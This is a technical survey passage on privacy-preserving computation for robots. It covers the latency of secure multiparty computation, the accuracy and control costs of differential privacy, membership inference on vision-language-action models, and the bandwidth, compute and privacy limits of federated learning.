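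Protection against cheating raised the time for Fishberg and colleagues' place comparison from 1.16 to 2.70 ms. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) reports an increase of 2.5 to 3.5 times for transformers on a local network. Neither protocol can stop a hijacked robot from supplying a false image as input.

### Vision models and transformers

*DegreeSpar* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran ViT-Base, a vision transformer, between two semi-honest parties on a machine with a 64-core processor. The parties use homomorphic encryption for matrix multiplications and exchange messages to compute functions such as softmax. On the middle network in the table, those functions took about 250 of the 373 seconds.

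| Network between the parties | ViT-Base | Compressed ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gigabits per second, 0.8 ms delay | 152 s | 57 s |
| 400 megabits per second, 4 ms delay | 373 s | 96 s |
| 100 megabits per second, 10 ms delay | 1,144 s | 366 s |

The compressed version replaces softmax and similar functions with simpler polynomials and drops the less important parts of each image, without revealing which parts. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.40% to 81.24%. The best time is still 1,700 times too long to keep up with a camera that takes 30 images a second.

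The three times for the uncompressed model fit the latency formula almost exactly if each image needs about 118 seconds of computing and 12.8 GB of data, and round trips add almost nothing. A large model is therefore limited by computing and bandwidth rather than by the round trips that limit a small one. Moving the server closer to the robot would barely help ViT-Base unless the link also had more bandwidth. Bandwidth mattered for AlexNet too in Trieu and colleagues' tests, where doubling it cut latency by about 30%.

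Newer systems use function secret sharing, which gives each party a key for evaluating its part of a function, such as a comparison, with far fewer messages. The keys are large, and each works only once. *FuseFSS* (2026), which runs language models this way on two GPUs, reports the time to generate keys separately from the time to answer a request. It uses a mathematical model to calculate the effect of different networks.

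*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* proposes giving each party a trusted hardware module, and reports a time of 3.83 seconds for BERT-Base on a local network, including protection against cheating. By its figures, a comparable design without the modules would take about 44 seconds, or about 6 seconds excluding key delivery. Even 3.83 seconds is ten times the spare time in an action chunk, and BERT-Base is much smaller than a VLA.

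### Have two robots seen the same place?

SMPC makes more sense when several parties each have data that the others are not allowed to see. Robots that build a map together, for example, need to detect when two of them have visited the same place. They usually do this by broadcasting a descriptor of each camera image, a list of numbers that summarises the scene.

Fishberg and colleagues showed that a hijacked robot can misuse these descriptors. They reconstructed rough versions of the original images from lists of 1,536 numbers, and also worked out another robot's path through an office. Their system, CILC, compares two descriptors under SMPC and reveals only whether they are similar enough to count as a match. The robots exchange images only after a match.

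The comparison is fast because each robot first scales its own descriptor to a standard length. The robots then only have to multiply the descriptors entry by entry and add up the products, which takes 2.70 ms and 0.075 MB with protection against cheating. Adding up the absolute differences instead requires checking the sign of every difference, which took 194 ms and raised the number of messages from 29 to 2,657.

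These benchmarks ran on a desktop processor with triples prepared in advance, though the researchers report comparable performance on two real robots. Over a link with 5 ms round trips, 29 messages sent one after another could take up to 145 ms. Comparing a new image with 1,000 stored ones, one at a time, would take 2.7 seconds of computing and 75 MB. These delays are acceptable for building a map, which can lag behind the robot, but not for controlling the robot.

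### Finding a position on a private map

A hospital might want a delivery robot to find its way without giving the robot's maker a full map of the building. The robot also shouldn't send out pictures of patients. Choncholas and colleagues designed Snail for such cases. It matches points the robot recognises in an image with points on the map, and adjusts the estimated camera position until the two sets line up.

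An ordinary program stops adjusting the location estimate when it is good enough, but the number of steps would then reveal something about the location. A simple protected version always runs the maximum of 20 steps. Snail runs one step per request, and the servers can't detect whether the next request continues with the same image or starts a new one. Together with a shortcut inside each step, this made Snail 100 to 1,000 times faster than the simple version.

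Snail took 11 seconds to calculate a position from six points, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. With 256 points, it took 160 seconds and the servers exchanged 64 GB. The researchers also built a small robot, which moved 10 cm between position fixes at about 0.01 metres per second. At 1.5 m/s, a robot would travel about 16 metres during an 11-second calculation, so it couldn't use Snail to steer. It could use Snail to find its starting position and then track its own movement with other sensors.

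In that test, the robot held both the image and the map and sent the work to two servers to save power. This cut its Raspberry Pi's power use from 3.7 to 2.8 watts, a small gain for a delay of about ten seconds. When the hospital holds the map, the system must also match the image with the right map points without revealing either, which Choncholas and colleagues leave to future work. Snail also assumes semi-honest parties.

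### Checking routes between rival companies

Delivery drones from two companies need to avoid each other, but their routes reveal where the customers live. *Privacy-Preserving Drone Navigation Through Homomorphic Encryption for Collision Avoidance* (Luedeman, Baum and colleagues, 2025) divides each route into straight segments. Two segments normally cross if each one's endpoints lie on opposite sides of the other. The drones check this together using homomorphic encryption, and one changes altitude if the routes cross.

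Checking one pair of segments took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.1 seconds for a method based on garbled circuits. On two Raspberry Pi 4 computers, the average was 16.5 seconds. If each route had five segments, checking all 25 pairs one after another at 4.4 seconds each would take 110 seconds. Drones could do this before take-off, but a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 44 metres during a single 4.4-second check. The check also does not account for time, so it reports a conflict even if the drones would pass the crossing point ten minutes apart.

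Robots can use decoys to coordinate routes without encrypting the whole calculation. In *Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding* (Lev Lehman, Stern and Shani, 2026), each robot submits its real start and destination along with several false ones. An ordinary planner finds collision-free paths for all of them, and each robot follows only its real path. With four decoys per robot, the planner must find 100 paths for 20 robots, and the real robots take detours to avoid decoy paths. The method hides each location among at least five possibilities during planning, which is weaker than hiding it completely. It also needs extra rules to keep robots from seeing one another along the way.

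### Cooperative driving

*A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (Yuca, Matyunin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a lost car calculate its position from three nearby cars without any of them revealing where they are. A version that uses two-party garbled circuits takes 0.35 seconds and uses about 1 MB of data. A version in which all the cars compute together takes 2.65 seconds. A car moving at 50 km/h travels about 5 metres during the faster computation and 37 metres during the slower one. Either version could help with navigation, but both are too slow to keep a car in its lane.

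Yuca and colleagues found few systems in which cars run SMPC directly with one another. They suggest the likely reasons are large fleets, limited computing power, real-time demands and lost connections. Most designs use servers instead, but these can also cause delays. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* notes that a two-server lane-change protocol can run only as fast as the slower server. It also reports that protocols designed for particular vehicle tasks have run up to several hundred times faster than general-purpose ones, though a car must still be able to brake without waiting for either server.

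Traffic lights are an easier case because they can work with totals, such as the number of cars approaching from each direction. *Privacy-Preserving Adaptive Traffic Signal Control in a Connected Vehicle Environment* (2023) uses secret sharing to combine data from connected vehicles, and a car's data stays hidden unless all the parties holding its pieces collude. After the first exchange of pieces, the parties can add them without sending more messages until they compute the final total, and a traffic light can wait a second or two for the result.

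## What does differential privacy cost in accuracy and in control?

A model trained with differential privacy (DP) runs as fast as one trained without it, but it is usually less accurate, especially when the training data come from few homes. No published vision-language-action model (VLA) seems to have been trained this way. A robot can also add noise to live data before sending it. This works well for statistics from many robots but badly for video. If the noise enters a control loop, it reaches the motors.

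### What epsilon and delta promise

Suppose a maker trains a model on recordings from 10,000 homes. Let D be the full dataset and D′ the same dataset without one family's recordings. Training involves chance, so the finished model M(D) varies from run to run. Le Ny and Pappas (2012), in *Differentially Private Filtering*, call such a process (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

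P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

If the family participates, the probability of any outcome is at most e^ε times what it would be without them, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 1, a result that had a 1% chance without the family has at most about a 2.7% chance with them, plus δ. The allowance needs to be tiny, because a program that published each home's recordings with a probability of 1% would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.01 and expose about 100 of the 10,000 homes.

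Le Ny and Pappas also prove that further computation on a private result can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. A robot can therefore run a privately trained model any number of times without losing any more privacy. The guarantee doesn't cover recordings that the maker later uses for more training.

### How private training works

The usual method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that example. DP-SGD adds three steps:

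1. **Clipping.** The program shortens any gradient longer than a limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of zC to every entry, and divides by the number of examples. The noise multiplier z sets the strength of the protection.
3. **Accounting.** Every update uses up some privacy, so the program tracks the total ε and stops before it exceeds the chosen budget.

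The noise affects every weight the maker trains. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025) show in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* that the noise's expected squared length is proportional to the number of weights, d. After averaging over K records, the noise is therefore about z√d/K times as long as the longest possible average gradient. The table gives this ratio for z = 1 when every record contributes to every update.

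| Weights trained | 200 records | 10,000 records | 1 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263,424 (a small add-on) | 2.6 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 10 million (Helix 02's balance network) | 16 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| 3.1 billion (GR00T N1.7) | 280 | 5.6 | 0.06 |

A model can still learn when the ratio is above 1, because the noise partly cancels over many updates while the gradients tend to point in similar directions. But the ratio explains why private training works better with large batches and few weights. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that the usefulness of DP-SGD for language models depends on very large batches. The smallest model in the table comes from *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which trained only this part of a medical model, with ε = 2, and froze the rest.

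### What it costs in accuracy

*Bodhi VLM* (2026) cites two vision models trained with DP on very large collections of web images, both with ε = 8. ViP reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet and its successor, DP-Cap, reached 65.8%, compared with 81.4% for the unprotected ViT-Base that Cai and colleagues used. The comparison is loose because the models learned from different data, but the gap is large for a guarantee that still lets one training example change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000. In tests by Trieu and colleagues on car data, the accuracy loss reached 35% with AlexNet but stayed under 18% with the smaller LeNet-5.

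The loss can be smaller if the maker doesn't change the model's weights. Ngong, Reza and Near (2026), in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, condensed hundreds of example questions and answers about images into a set of numbers, added noise once, and used the result to steer an existing model. With ε = 1, the model answered 50% of questions correctly on the VizWiz test, compared with 55% without noise and 35% without examples. Nobody appears to have tried this with robot demonstrations.

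Training a whole VLA from scratch with differential privacy would be a bigger step. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the first billion-parameter language model trained this way as recent, and GR00T N1.7 has three billion parameters.

The closest evidence for robots comes from Rio and colleagues, who trained small networks by trial and error in simulation. Their method computes one update from all of a user's data, clips it, averages the clipped updates over many users, and adds noise to the average. Higher scores in the table are better.

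| Simulated task | No protection | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 493 | 496 (z = 1) | 376 (z = 3) |
| Swinging up a two-link pendulum | −82 | −83 (z = 1) | −90 (z = 3) |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 2,106 | 1,549 (z = 0.05) | 1,328 (z = 0.1) |
| Hopping on one leg (Hopper) | 2,208 | 645 (z = 0.05) | 809 (z = 0.1) |

On the first two tasks, protection reduced performance by almost nothing until ε fell to about 1. Running and hopping have more joints to control, and the researchers had to use far less noise. Even so, the running score fell by 26 to 37% and the hopping score by 63 to 71%.

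A walking robot trained like those two policies would move worse and give the people in its data practically no formal protection. For z = 0.1, Rio and colleagues give an ε of about 38 on another task, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of 3 × 10¹⁶. The exact formula for a single release with Gaussian noise gives an ε of about 80 at δ = 0.001, which is an even weaker guarantee.

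### What robot policies reveal about their demonstrations

Robot policies trained without DP can leak a lot about their training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell which demonstrations a VLA was trained on. Using four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, they fine-tuned each model on half of the demonstrations and kept the other half for comparison. The main tests used OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates actions as tokens.

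The simplest attack runs the model on the images from a demonstration and measures how closely its actions match the recorded ones. A close match suggests that the model trained on that demonstration. The researchers scored attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack rates a random training example as more likely to be training data than a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

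| Attack using only the model's actions | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Match with one recorded step | 0.923 | 0.973 |
| Match over a whole demonstration | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| Smoothness of the model's movements | 0.999 | 0.55 to 0.66 |

For OpenVLA, the attack on whole demonstrations separated 100 training demonstrations from 100 others without error in all four sets. Given only a single step, it identified 70% of training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. DP with ε = 1 for each demonstration would limit the share identified to about 2.7% at the same false-positive rate, whatever method the attacker used.

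The smoothness attack needs only the images and the instruction, not the recorded actions. It worked on OpenVLA because the model produced smoother movements in situations it had trained on, but it was much weaker on π0-FAST.

These attacks confirm that a known recording was in the training data, but they don't reconstruct a living room the attacker has never seen. Confirmation can still be harmful, for example if it shows that a patient took part in a trial of care robots. It can also help a family check whether a robot maker used their recordings without permission.

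The small datasets probably made the leak worse. On one dataset, OpenVLA trained on 216 demonstrations for 25,000 updates of 128 examples each, so it used steps from each demonstration about 15,000 times on average. A model trained on many thousands of homes might memorise less, but Peng and colleagues didn't test that.

Stopping training early wouldn't help much. The single-step AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the first 1,000 updates, by which point the robot succeeded at 60% of its tasks, and reached 0.91 by 3,000. Adding noise to the finished model's actions reduced the leak but also sharply reduced task success. The best compromise was switching off random parts of the network during each run, which cut the AUC to 0.72 with 67% success, compared with about 70% for the unmodified model late in training. None of the five defences tested was DP training, and stronger defences designed for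 VLAs were left to future work. Gong and colleagues likewise found that earlier reviews of such robots covered privacy less thoroughly than security.

### Whom should the guarantee cover?

An ε means little unless the maker states what counts as one record. In the medical model above, one record is one image. *PrivORL* (2025), which generates artificial training data for robots and other agents, distinguishes between protecting a single step and protecting a whole trajectory. The US standards institute NIST gives guidance on judging such claims in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025).

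Protecting each frame separately gives a family little privacy. A 20-second demonstration at 30 frames a second contains 600 images of the same kitchen. If the guarantee is ε = 2 for each image, adding the values gives a bound of ε = 1,200 for all 600 together. A household-level guarantee covers everything recorded in one home, just as Rio and colleagues' method covers all of one user's data.

Protecting whole households instead of single demonstrations leaves the maker with fewer records to hide each one among. If 10,000 homes each supply 100 demonstrations, the maker has a million demonstrations but only 10,000 households. For the same z, the noise is 100 times larger relative to the gradients. Training a small add-on could still work, but training all of GR00T's weights would add noise several times larger than the gradient.

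Employees who steer robots remotely need separate consideration. If 50 operators recorded all those demonstrations, each operator's way of moving would appear in about 20,000 of them, across many homes. A guarantee that protects each household wouldn't hide it. Protecting each operator instead would mean treating all of that person's demonstrations as one record, which would leave only 50 records.

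DP also conflicts with personalisation. If a robot learns that its owner never eats onions, a DP guarantee for that owner would have to hide that preference. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, point out that anyone who can run a personalised robot can infer the user's preferences by watching it, even if the training data are secure. Their system requires a password or another key for personalised behaviour, and without the key the robot uses its general behaviour. In their tests this hides preferences from other users, but it doesn't provide a mathematical limit on what can be inferred, as DP does.

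### Noise on every frame

A robot can also apply DP to the images, positions or maps it sends out. Each release then uses up part of the privacy budget, and a camera makes 1,800 releases a minute. According to the simple rule in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), the separate values of ε add up. At ε = 0.1 per frame, one minute costs

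1,800 × 0.1 = 180

A tighter bound, called advanced composition, takes into account that the random noise rarely gives away the maximum in every frame. For k releases and an extra allowance δ, the total is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 1,800 and δ = 0.00001, this is 20.4 + 18.9, or about 39. That is much less than 180, but it still allows a factor of more than 10¹⁶. To keep the total for one minute at 1, the robot would need an ε of about 0.005 per frame.

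Suppose a robot reports its position along a 10-metre corridor, and an observer shouldn't be able to tell one end from the other. A standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the corridor's length divided by ε. At ε = 0.1, the scale is 100 metres, so a single report is useless. But if the robot stands still for a minute, an observer can average its 1,800 reports and find its position to within about 3 metres. Keeping the total ε for that minute at 1 would require a scale of about 2 kilometres.

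The same method adds too much noise to be useful for images. At ε = 0.1, hiding which 224 by 224 pixel image the robot took would need noise with a scale of 384 million on every colour value, and those values only range from 0 to 255.

A map changes slowly, so the robot could release it once, but it describes a single home, and noise strong enough to make it pass for a map of any other home would make it useless for navigation. Removing detail instead of adding noise doesn't reliably hide which home is described. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) tested three simplified representations in simulated homes. All three still allowed perfect navigation, but an attempt to link each one to its home succeeded on the first guess in 53 to 97% of cases.

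### Noise inside a control loop

A remote controller that steers a robot using noisy readings sends noisy commands. The elbow controller described earlier multiplies the position error by −8.3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, would typically shift its command by 0.42, when the correct command was only −0.604. The motor would receive a different random error 1,000 times a second. *Privacy Preservation by Local Design in Cooperative Networked Control Systems* (2022) adds that these deviations accumulate, because each wrong command changes the next reading.

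A Kalman filter can remove part of the noise. It predicts the next reading from a model of the robot's motion, then combines the prediction with the noisy measurement. Filtering doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, by Le Ny and Pappas's theorem. But if the cloud controls the robot and isn't supposed to know its position, it can steer the robot no more accurately than it can estimate that position.

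*Differentially Private LQ Control* (Yazdani, Jones and colleagues, 2018) simulated 100 vehicles that sent noisy positions and speeds to a cloud controller ten times a second. With ε = 1.1 and δ = 0.001, the noise had a standard deviation of 2.96, compared with target values of 1. The controller still kept the vehicles near their targets. Privacy increased a combined measure of tracking error and control effort, but the increase became modest over time.

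In a related test with δ = 0.05, the filter's squared error grew from 2.95 at ε = 1 to 38.8 at ε = 0.1. The simulated vehicles also had large random disturbances of their own, so the results are weak evidence of how a robot arm would perform when it must place a cup within a few millimetres.

Yazdani and colleagues avoid the composition problem by treating the whole journey as one release. The noise stays the same however long the journey lasts, but the guarantee covers only journeys that differ by up to a set total distance. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their readings, and the noise level they use corresponds to a limit of 1. Two paths that run 1 metre apart for ten seconds, or 100 readings, have a distance of 10, so hiding which path the robot took would need ten times as much noise.

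*Differential Privacy on Affine Manifolds* (2026) also simulated vehicles controlled from the cloud. The speed error faded over time, but the position error didn't, and both grew as ε decreased.

### Noise on a released copy

A robot can avoid these problems by steering with its exact readings and adding noise only to the copy it sends out.

Differential privacy works best for totals and averages. *A Two-Stage Architecture for Differentially Private Kalman Filtering and LQG Control* (2017) distinguishes between adding noise to the original signals and adding it to the final result. Suppose a hospital wants the average speed of 100 delivery robots, each moving at 0 to 1.5 m/s, to find out whether the corridors are crowded. One robot can change the average by at most 0.015 m/s. With ε = 1, a trusted server could add noise to the average with a standard deviation of about 0.02 m/s. If the robots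 don't trust the server, each has to add noise to its own speed, and the error in the average rises to about 0.2 m/s. Publishing the average every hour would use up the privacy budget more slowly than a video stream would.

Adding noise to the copy of the data that a robot shares can still be dangerous if another machine relies on it. *GDPR-Aware Trajectory Sharing for ISAC-Assisted Robot Navigation* (2026) added errors to positions that robots share to predict collisions. Errors of up to 0.2 metres made little difference, but the system missed 27.6% of conflicts at 0.7 metres and 37.1% at 1 metre. Over the tested range, larger errors cut the paper's measure of privacy leakage from 52.6% to 15.0%. The paper suggests varying the error with the quality of the sensing at each point, so that already uncertain positions don't get unnecessary noise. Robots could also share rough positions for planning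 routes and use their own exact sensor readings to avoid each other at close range.

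## What does federated learning protect, and what does it cost a fleet?

Federated learning (FL) keeps a family's recordings on their own robot while the robot helps train a shared model, but the updates the robot sends can still reveal something about those recordings. For a large vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot would need roughly half an hour of computing per training round, plus 40 seconds to 20 minutes for each transfer. In tests on real arms at separate sites, the shared model succeeded 16 to 25 percentage points less often than one trained on all the sites' data in one place.

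Federated learning affects only training, so it doesn't slow inference or protect the images a robot uses while it works. It also puts a trainable copy of the model on every robot, so it doesn't hide the maker's weights from the robots' owners.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times. Cai, Gao and colleagues, in *FedHIP*, used it to predict what a worker will do next in an assembly task. A round has five steps:

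1. The server sends the current model to every robot.
2. Each robot replaces its own copy with that model.
3. It trains the model for a while on its own recordings.
4. It uploads the changed weights.
5. The server averages the weights from all the robots to get the next model.

Robots with more training examples count for more. If robot k has nₖ examples and ends the round with weights wₖ, the new model is

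w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Suppose three homes have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after a round of training their values for one model weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The server averages these values in proportion to the number of examples in each home, which gives 0.44.

If each robot took only one training step per round, the result would be close to ordinary central training, but every step would need a transfer. Robots therefore take many steps between transfers. Dang and colleagues explain that this makes each robot's model drift towards whatever suits its own data. *FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025) simulated 400 robots in rooms with different lighting, textures and camera positions. On a block-sliding task, the shared model did best when each robot went through its data 25 times per round, and more local training made it worse.

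### What the robots have to send

A model with 3 billion weights of 2 bytes each is 6 GB, which takes 16 minutes to send at 50 megabits per second. An adapter with 20 million weights is 40 MB and takes about 6 seconds.

Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much this saving reduces performance in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning…*. They divided 40 simulated LIBERO tasks among eight clients (the participants in federated learning), with 250 training steps per round. Their adapter for π0.5 had 120 million weights.

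| Model | Full fine-tuning: size and success | Adapter: size and success | Success with central training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 7.24 GB, 97.5% | 0.24 GB, 97.5% | 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 (action part only) | 3.24 GB, 91.0% | 0.77 GB, 87.0% | 96.75% |
| SmolVLA | 0.81 GB, 75.25% | 0.08 GB, 55.25% | 90.0% |

The federated scores are slightly inflated, because each is the best from several rounds. Duan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to earlier training. π0.5 had already been trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, so it needed only small changes, whereas SmolVLA had been trained on about 100 hours. Adapters also learned more slowly than full fine-tuning, lagging by about 20 rounds with π0.5 and about 100 with SmolVLA.

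Over 100 rounds, a robot would upload 724 GB for the full π0.5 model or 24 GB for the adapter, and download the same amount. Uploading the recordings once would use less data than either. Each client in the simulation had about 34,000 frames, which would take up about 10 GB uncompressed with two 224 by 224 pixel images per frame. This is an exception to Cai and colleagues' claim that FL saves bandwidth because updates are usually smaller than the raw data.

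The amount of data the server receives grows with the fleet, reaching 2.4 TB per round if 10,000 robots each upload the adapter. The server can reduce this by choosing only a few robots each round, but some homes may then contribute nothing. Bou Betran and colleagues chose 20 of their 400 clients at random in each of 30 rounds, so each client had a 21% chance of never taking part.

### Training while the robot charges

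Most of the experiments with VLAs ran on much more powerful computers than a robot carries. *Co-VLA* (Li, Er and colleagues, 2026) reports about 82 seconds per round of 100 steps for a SmolVLA adapter, with two or three clients sharing each H100 GPU. Training time on a robot's own computer has to be estimated.

Jetson Thor has enough memory for the training. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes for every weight it changes, to store the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages. Training all of π0.5 therefore takes 58 GB, plus space for intermediate results, and Thor has 128 GB. With the adapter, the frozen model and the values stored to train the new weights take about 9 GB.

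Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each input token. With 3.6 billion weights, 800 tokens per example, 32 examples per step and 250 steps, one round takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. If Thor ran at 30% of its top speed for 16-bit numbers, a round would take 30 minutes and, at full power, use 65 watt-hours, or 8% of NEO's battery. A hundred rounds would take 50 hours and 6.5 kilowatt-hours. Training only an adapter saves up to a third of the arithmetic.

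The robot also needs its GPU to run the VLA while it works, so it should train while charging. An eight-hour night would fit about 15 rounds with the adapter, or seven with the full model because of the longer transfers. A hundred rounds would take about one week with the adapter or two with the full model. Nearly all of the 130 watts turns into heat while the battery is also warming up, so the robot may have to run its computer more slowly.

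These schedules assume that every robot is plugged in at the same time. Li and colleagues likewise had all clients take part in every round, but they list missing and slow clients as a problem for real use. A server can skip robots with slow connections, but the model then learns less from those homes.

### How well the shared model works on real arms

Three groups compared federated and central training on real arms:

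- Miao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *FedVLA*, assigned one task to each of four clients, including opening a drawer and sorting pill bottles. Their model contains several small networks called experts, which handle different inputs. The server gives more weight to updates from robots that used similar experts to the others.
- Li and colleagues used four clients with one task each, such as stacking or folding. Their method adds a penalty that pulls each client's model towards the shared one and grows if the two keep disagreeing.
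- Duan and colleagues trained π0.5 by federated averaging to stack coloured cubes, with demonstrations from arms at two or three sites.

| Study | Robots | Federated averaging | The study's own method | Central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | One UR3 arm | 53.3% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Li and colleagues | One SO-101 arm | 88.8% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | SO-101 arms at two sites | 55.0% | None | 70.8% |
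| Duan and colleagues | SO-101 arms at three sites | 43.3% | None | 67.8% |

The evidence for the two methods that matched central training is weaker than the table suggests. Miao and colleagues' success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth. If each task had 15 trials, their method and central training each succeeded in 38 of 60 trials and federated averaging in 32, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues' federated models processed four times as many examples per step as the central model, which may explain why their method beat it.

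Both groups also used a single arm, so their clients differed in task but not in hardware. Duan and colleagues' arms were all the same model, but their calibration differed. The angles recorded for one wrist joint were about 102 degrees apart between two sites and didn't overlap. If one arm reads −50 degrees where another reads +50, averaging their models could produce a command near zero, which is wrong for both. A model trained centrally on data from both arms can presumably learn to tell them apart. The federated model usually reached for the right cube but couldn't grasp it firmly or stack it precisely.

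Different robot bodies don't necessarily cause the same problem. Li and colleagues also trained on recordings from four types of robot, using equal computing for federated and central training. Compared with central training, their method's average error in predicting recorded actions was 1.3% higher, and federated averaging's was 4.3% higher. The recordings give the robot's hand position instead of its joint angles, which may avoid the calibration problem.

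Prediction error is an imperfect guide to success, however. In Bou Betran and colleagues' simulation, one method had a 55% larger error than federated averaging at closing a box but succeeded about as often. Federated averaging closed the box in 84% of trials and slid a block to its target in 24%, but failed every trial of putting an object on a peg or using a spatula. They give no results for central training, so the failures may be due to their small network, which took images of only 64 by 64 pixels as input, rather than to federated learning.

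FL can also train smaller models, which reduces all of these costs. *Federated Learning for Vision-based Obstacle Avoidance in the Internet of Robotic Things* (Yu, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2022) reports that learning together improved navigation for wheeled robots in several indoor environments. *FTI-SLAM* (Liu, Zhong and Si, 2024) applies FL to mapping with thermal cameras and motion sensors.

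### When a robot's own model is better

A shared model isn't always best for a particular home. In Cai and colleagues' FedHIP experiment, nine people built small stone columns while a partner played the robot and passed them parts. The model predicted the builder's next action from the movements of 13 points on the body.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Central | 87.7% |
| Federated, from scratch | 78.5 to 80.1% |
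| Federated, after pretraining on five people's pooled data | About 86% |
| One person's data, tested on everyone | 42.6% |
| One person's data, tested on that person | 87.0% |

A robot that helps only one person would have done better with a local model than with a shared one trained from scratch. But the test probably favours local training, because the researchers split each person's data at random, which could put nearly identical moments in both the training and test sets.

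As a compromise, a fleet can share part of the model and keep the rest local. When Duan and colleagues kept SmolVLA's action part on each client, average success rose from 75% to 86%, with each client tested only on its own tasks. But the shared part scored 0% without a client's local part, so a newly bought robot couldn't use it straight away.

### What an update can reveal

Sometimes an update contains the training data almost directly. For example, a neuron might receive two pixel values, 0.2 and 0.9, and have an error signal of −0.5. The gradient for each weight is the error signal times the pixel value, which gives −0.1 and −0.45. The gradient for the neuron's constant term is the error signal itself, −0.5. Anyone who sees all three gradients can divide the first two by the third and recover both pixels.

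Adding up the gradients of many images prevents this simple division, so attackers search for the images instead. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that starts with a random image, computes its gradient, and keeps adjusting the image until its gradient matches the real one. The attack worked on LeNet-5, a small network, with the tiny photographs of CIFAR-100. A second attack, which tested whether a given image was in the training data, had an AUC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A third, which tested whether the data had a private property such as a participant's gender, had an AUC of 0.99.

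A VLA update is harder to attack because it combines the effects of 8,000 examples after 250 steps of 32 examples each, so these results don't show that a server could rebuild a picture of someone's living room from it. But attackers don't always need to reconstruct the data. Peng and colleagues identified training demonstrations using only the behaviour of a finished VLA, and FL also produces a finished model. Miao and colleagues say FedVLA ensures that user data remains private, but they didn't test any attacks.

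The attacker could be the server or the owner of a participating robot. Every participating robot receives the new model each round, so its owner can subtract the previous version to get the whole fleet's combined update. The attack on private properties uses this difference.

### Hiding each update in a total

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose robots A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 25 for B and C. One robot in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

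- A sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60.
- B sends 5 − 40 + 25 = −10.
- C sends 2 − 17 − 25 = −40.

The random numbers cancel out, so the total is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. In a real system the numbers wrap around at a limit, so each message looks random. If a robot loses its connection partway through, its random numbers no longer cancel. The robots use secret sharing beforehand so that a large enough group of the other robots can help the server remove those numbers.

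With 100 robots, the overhead is modest for an adapter. The sum of 100 16-bit numbers can take up 23 bits, so π0.5's adapter update grows from 0.24 to 0.35 GB and takes 55 seconds to upload instead of 38. Each robot must also generate 99 sets of random numbers, about 34 GB in total, which takes 17 seconds at 2 GB a second. Generating them for the full model would take about nine minutes.

Secure aggregation makes sabotage harder to detect. A hijacked robot could send an update that trains the whole fleet to drop plates, and the server couldn't inspect it. Many defences work by flagging updates that differ from the rest. Dang and colleagues point out that these work poorly even when the server can see every update, because honest updates from very different devices also look unusual. FedVLA's server also needs data on which experts each robot used, and hiding the weights wouldn't hide that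 data.

The total of the robots' updates can still reveal something about one home, particularly if few robots take part. Differential privacy (DP) limits this by adding noise. It suits FL because each household sends a single update, which the robot can clip. Small adapters also help because they keep the noise smaller relative to the update. With 10,000 homes and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise vector would be about as long as the largest possible average update for π0.5's adapter, and six times as long as that update for the full model.

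### Training inside a trusted execution environment

Secure aggregation doesn't stop an intruder on the robot from reading gradients as the robot computes them. Ait Messaoud and colleagues addressed this with GradSec, which trains the model's most revealing layers inside TrustZone. They tested it on a Raspberry Pi and say that programs in TrustZone usually have 3 to 5 MB of secure memory.

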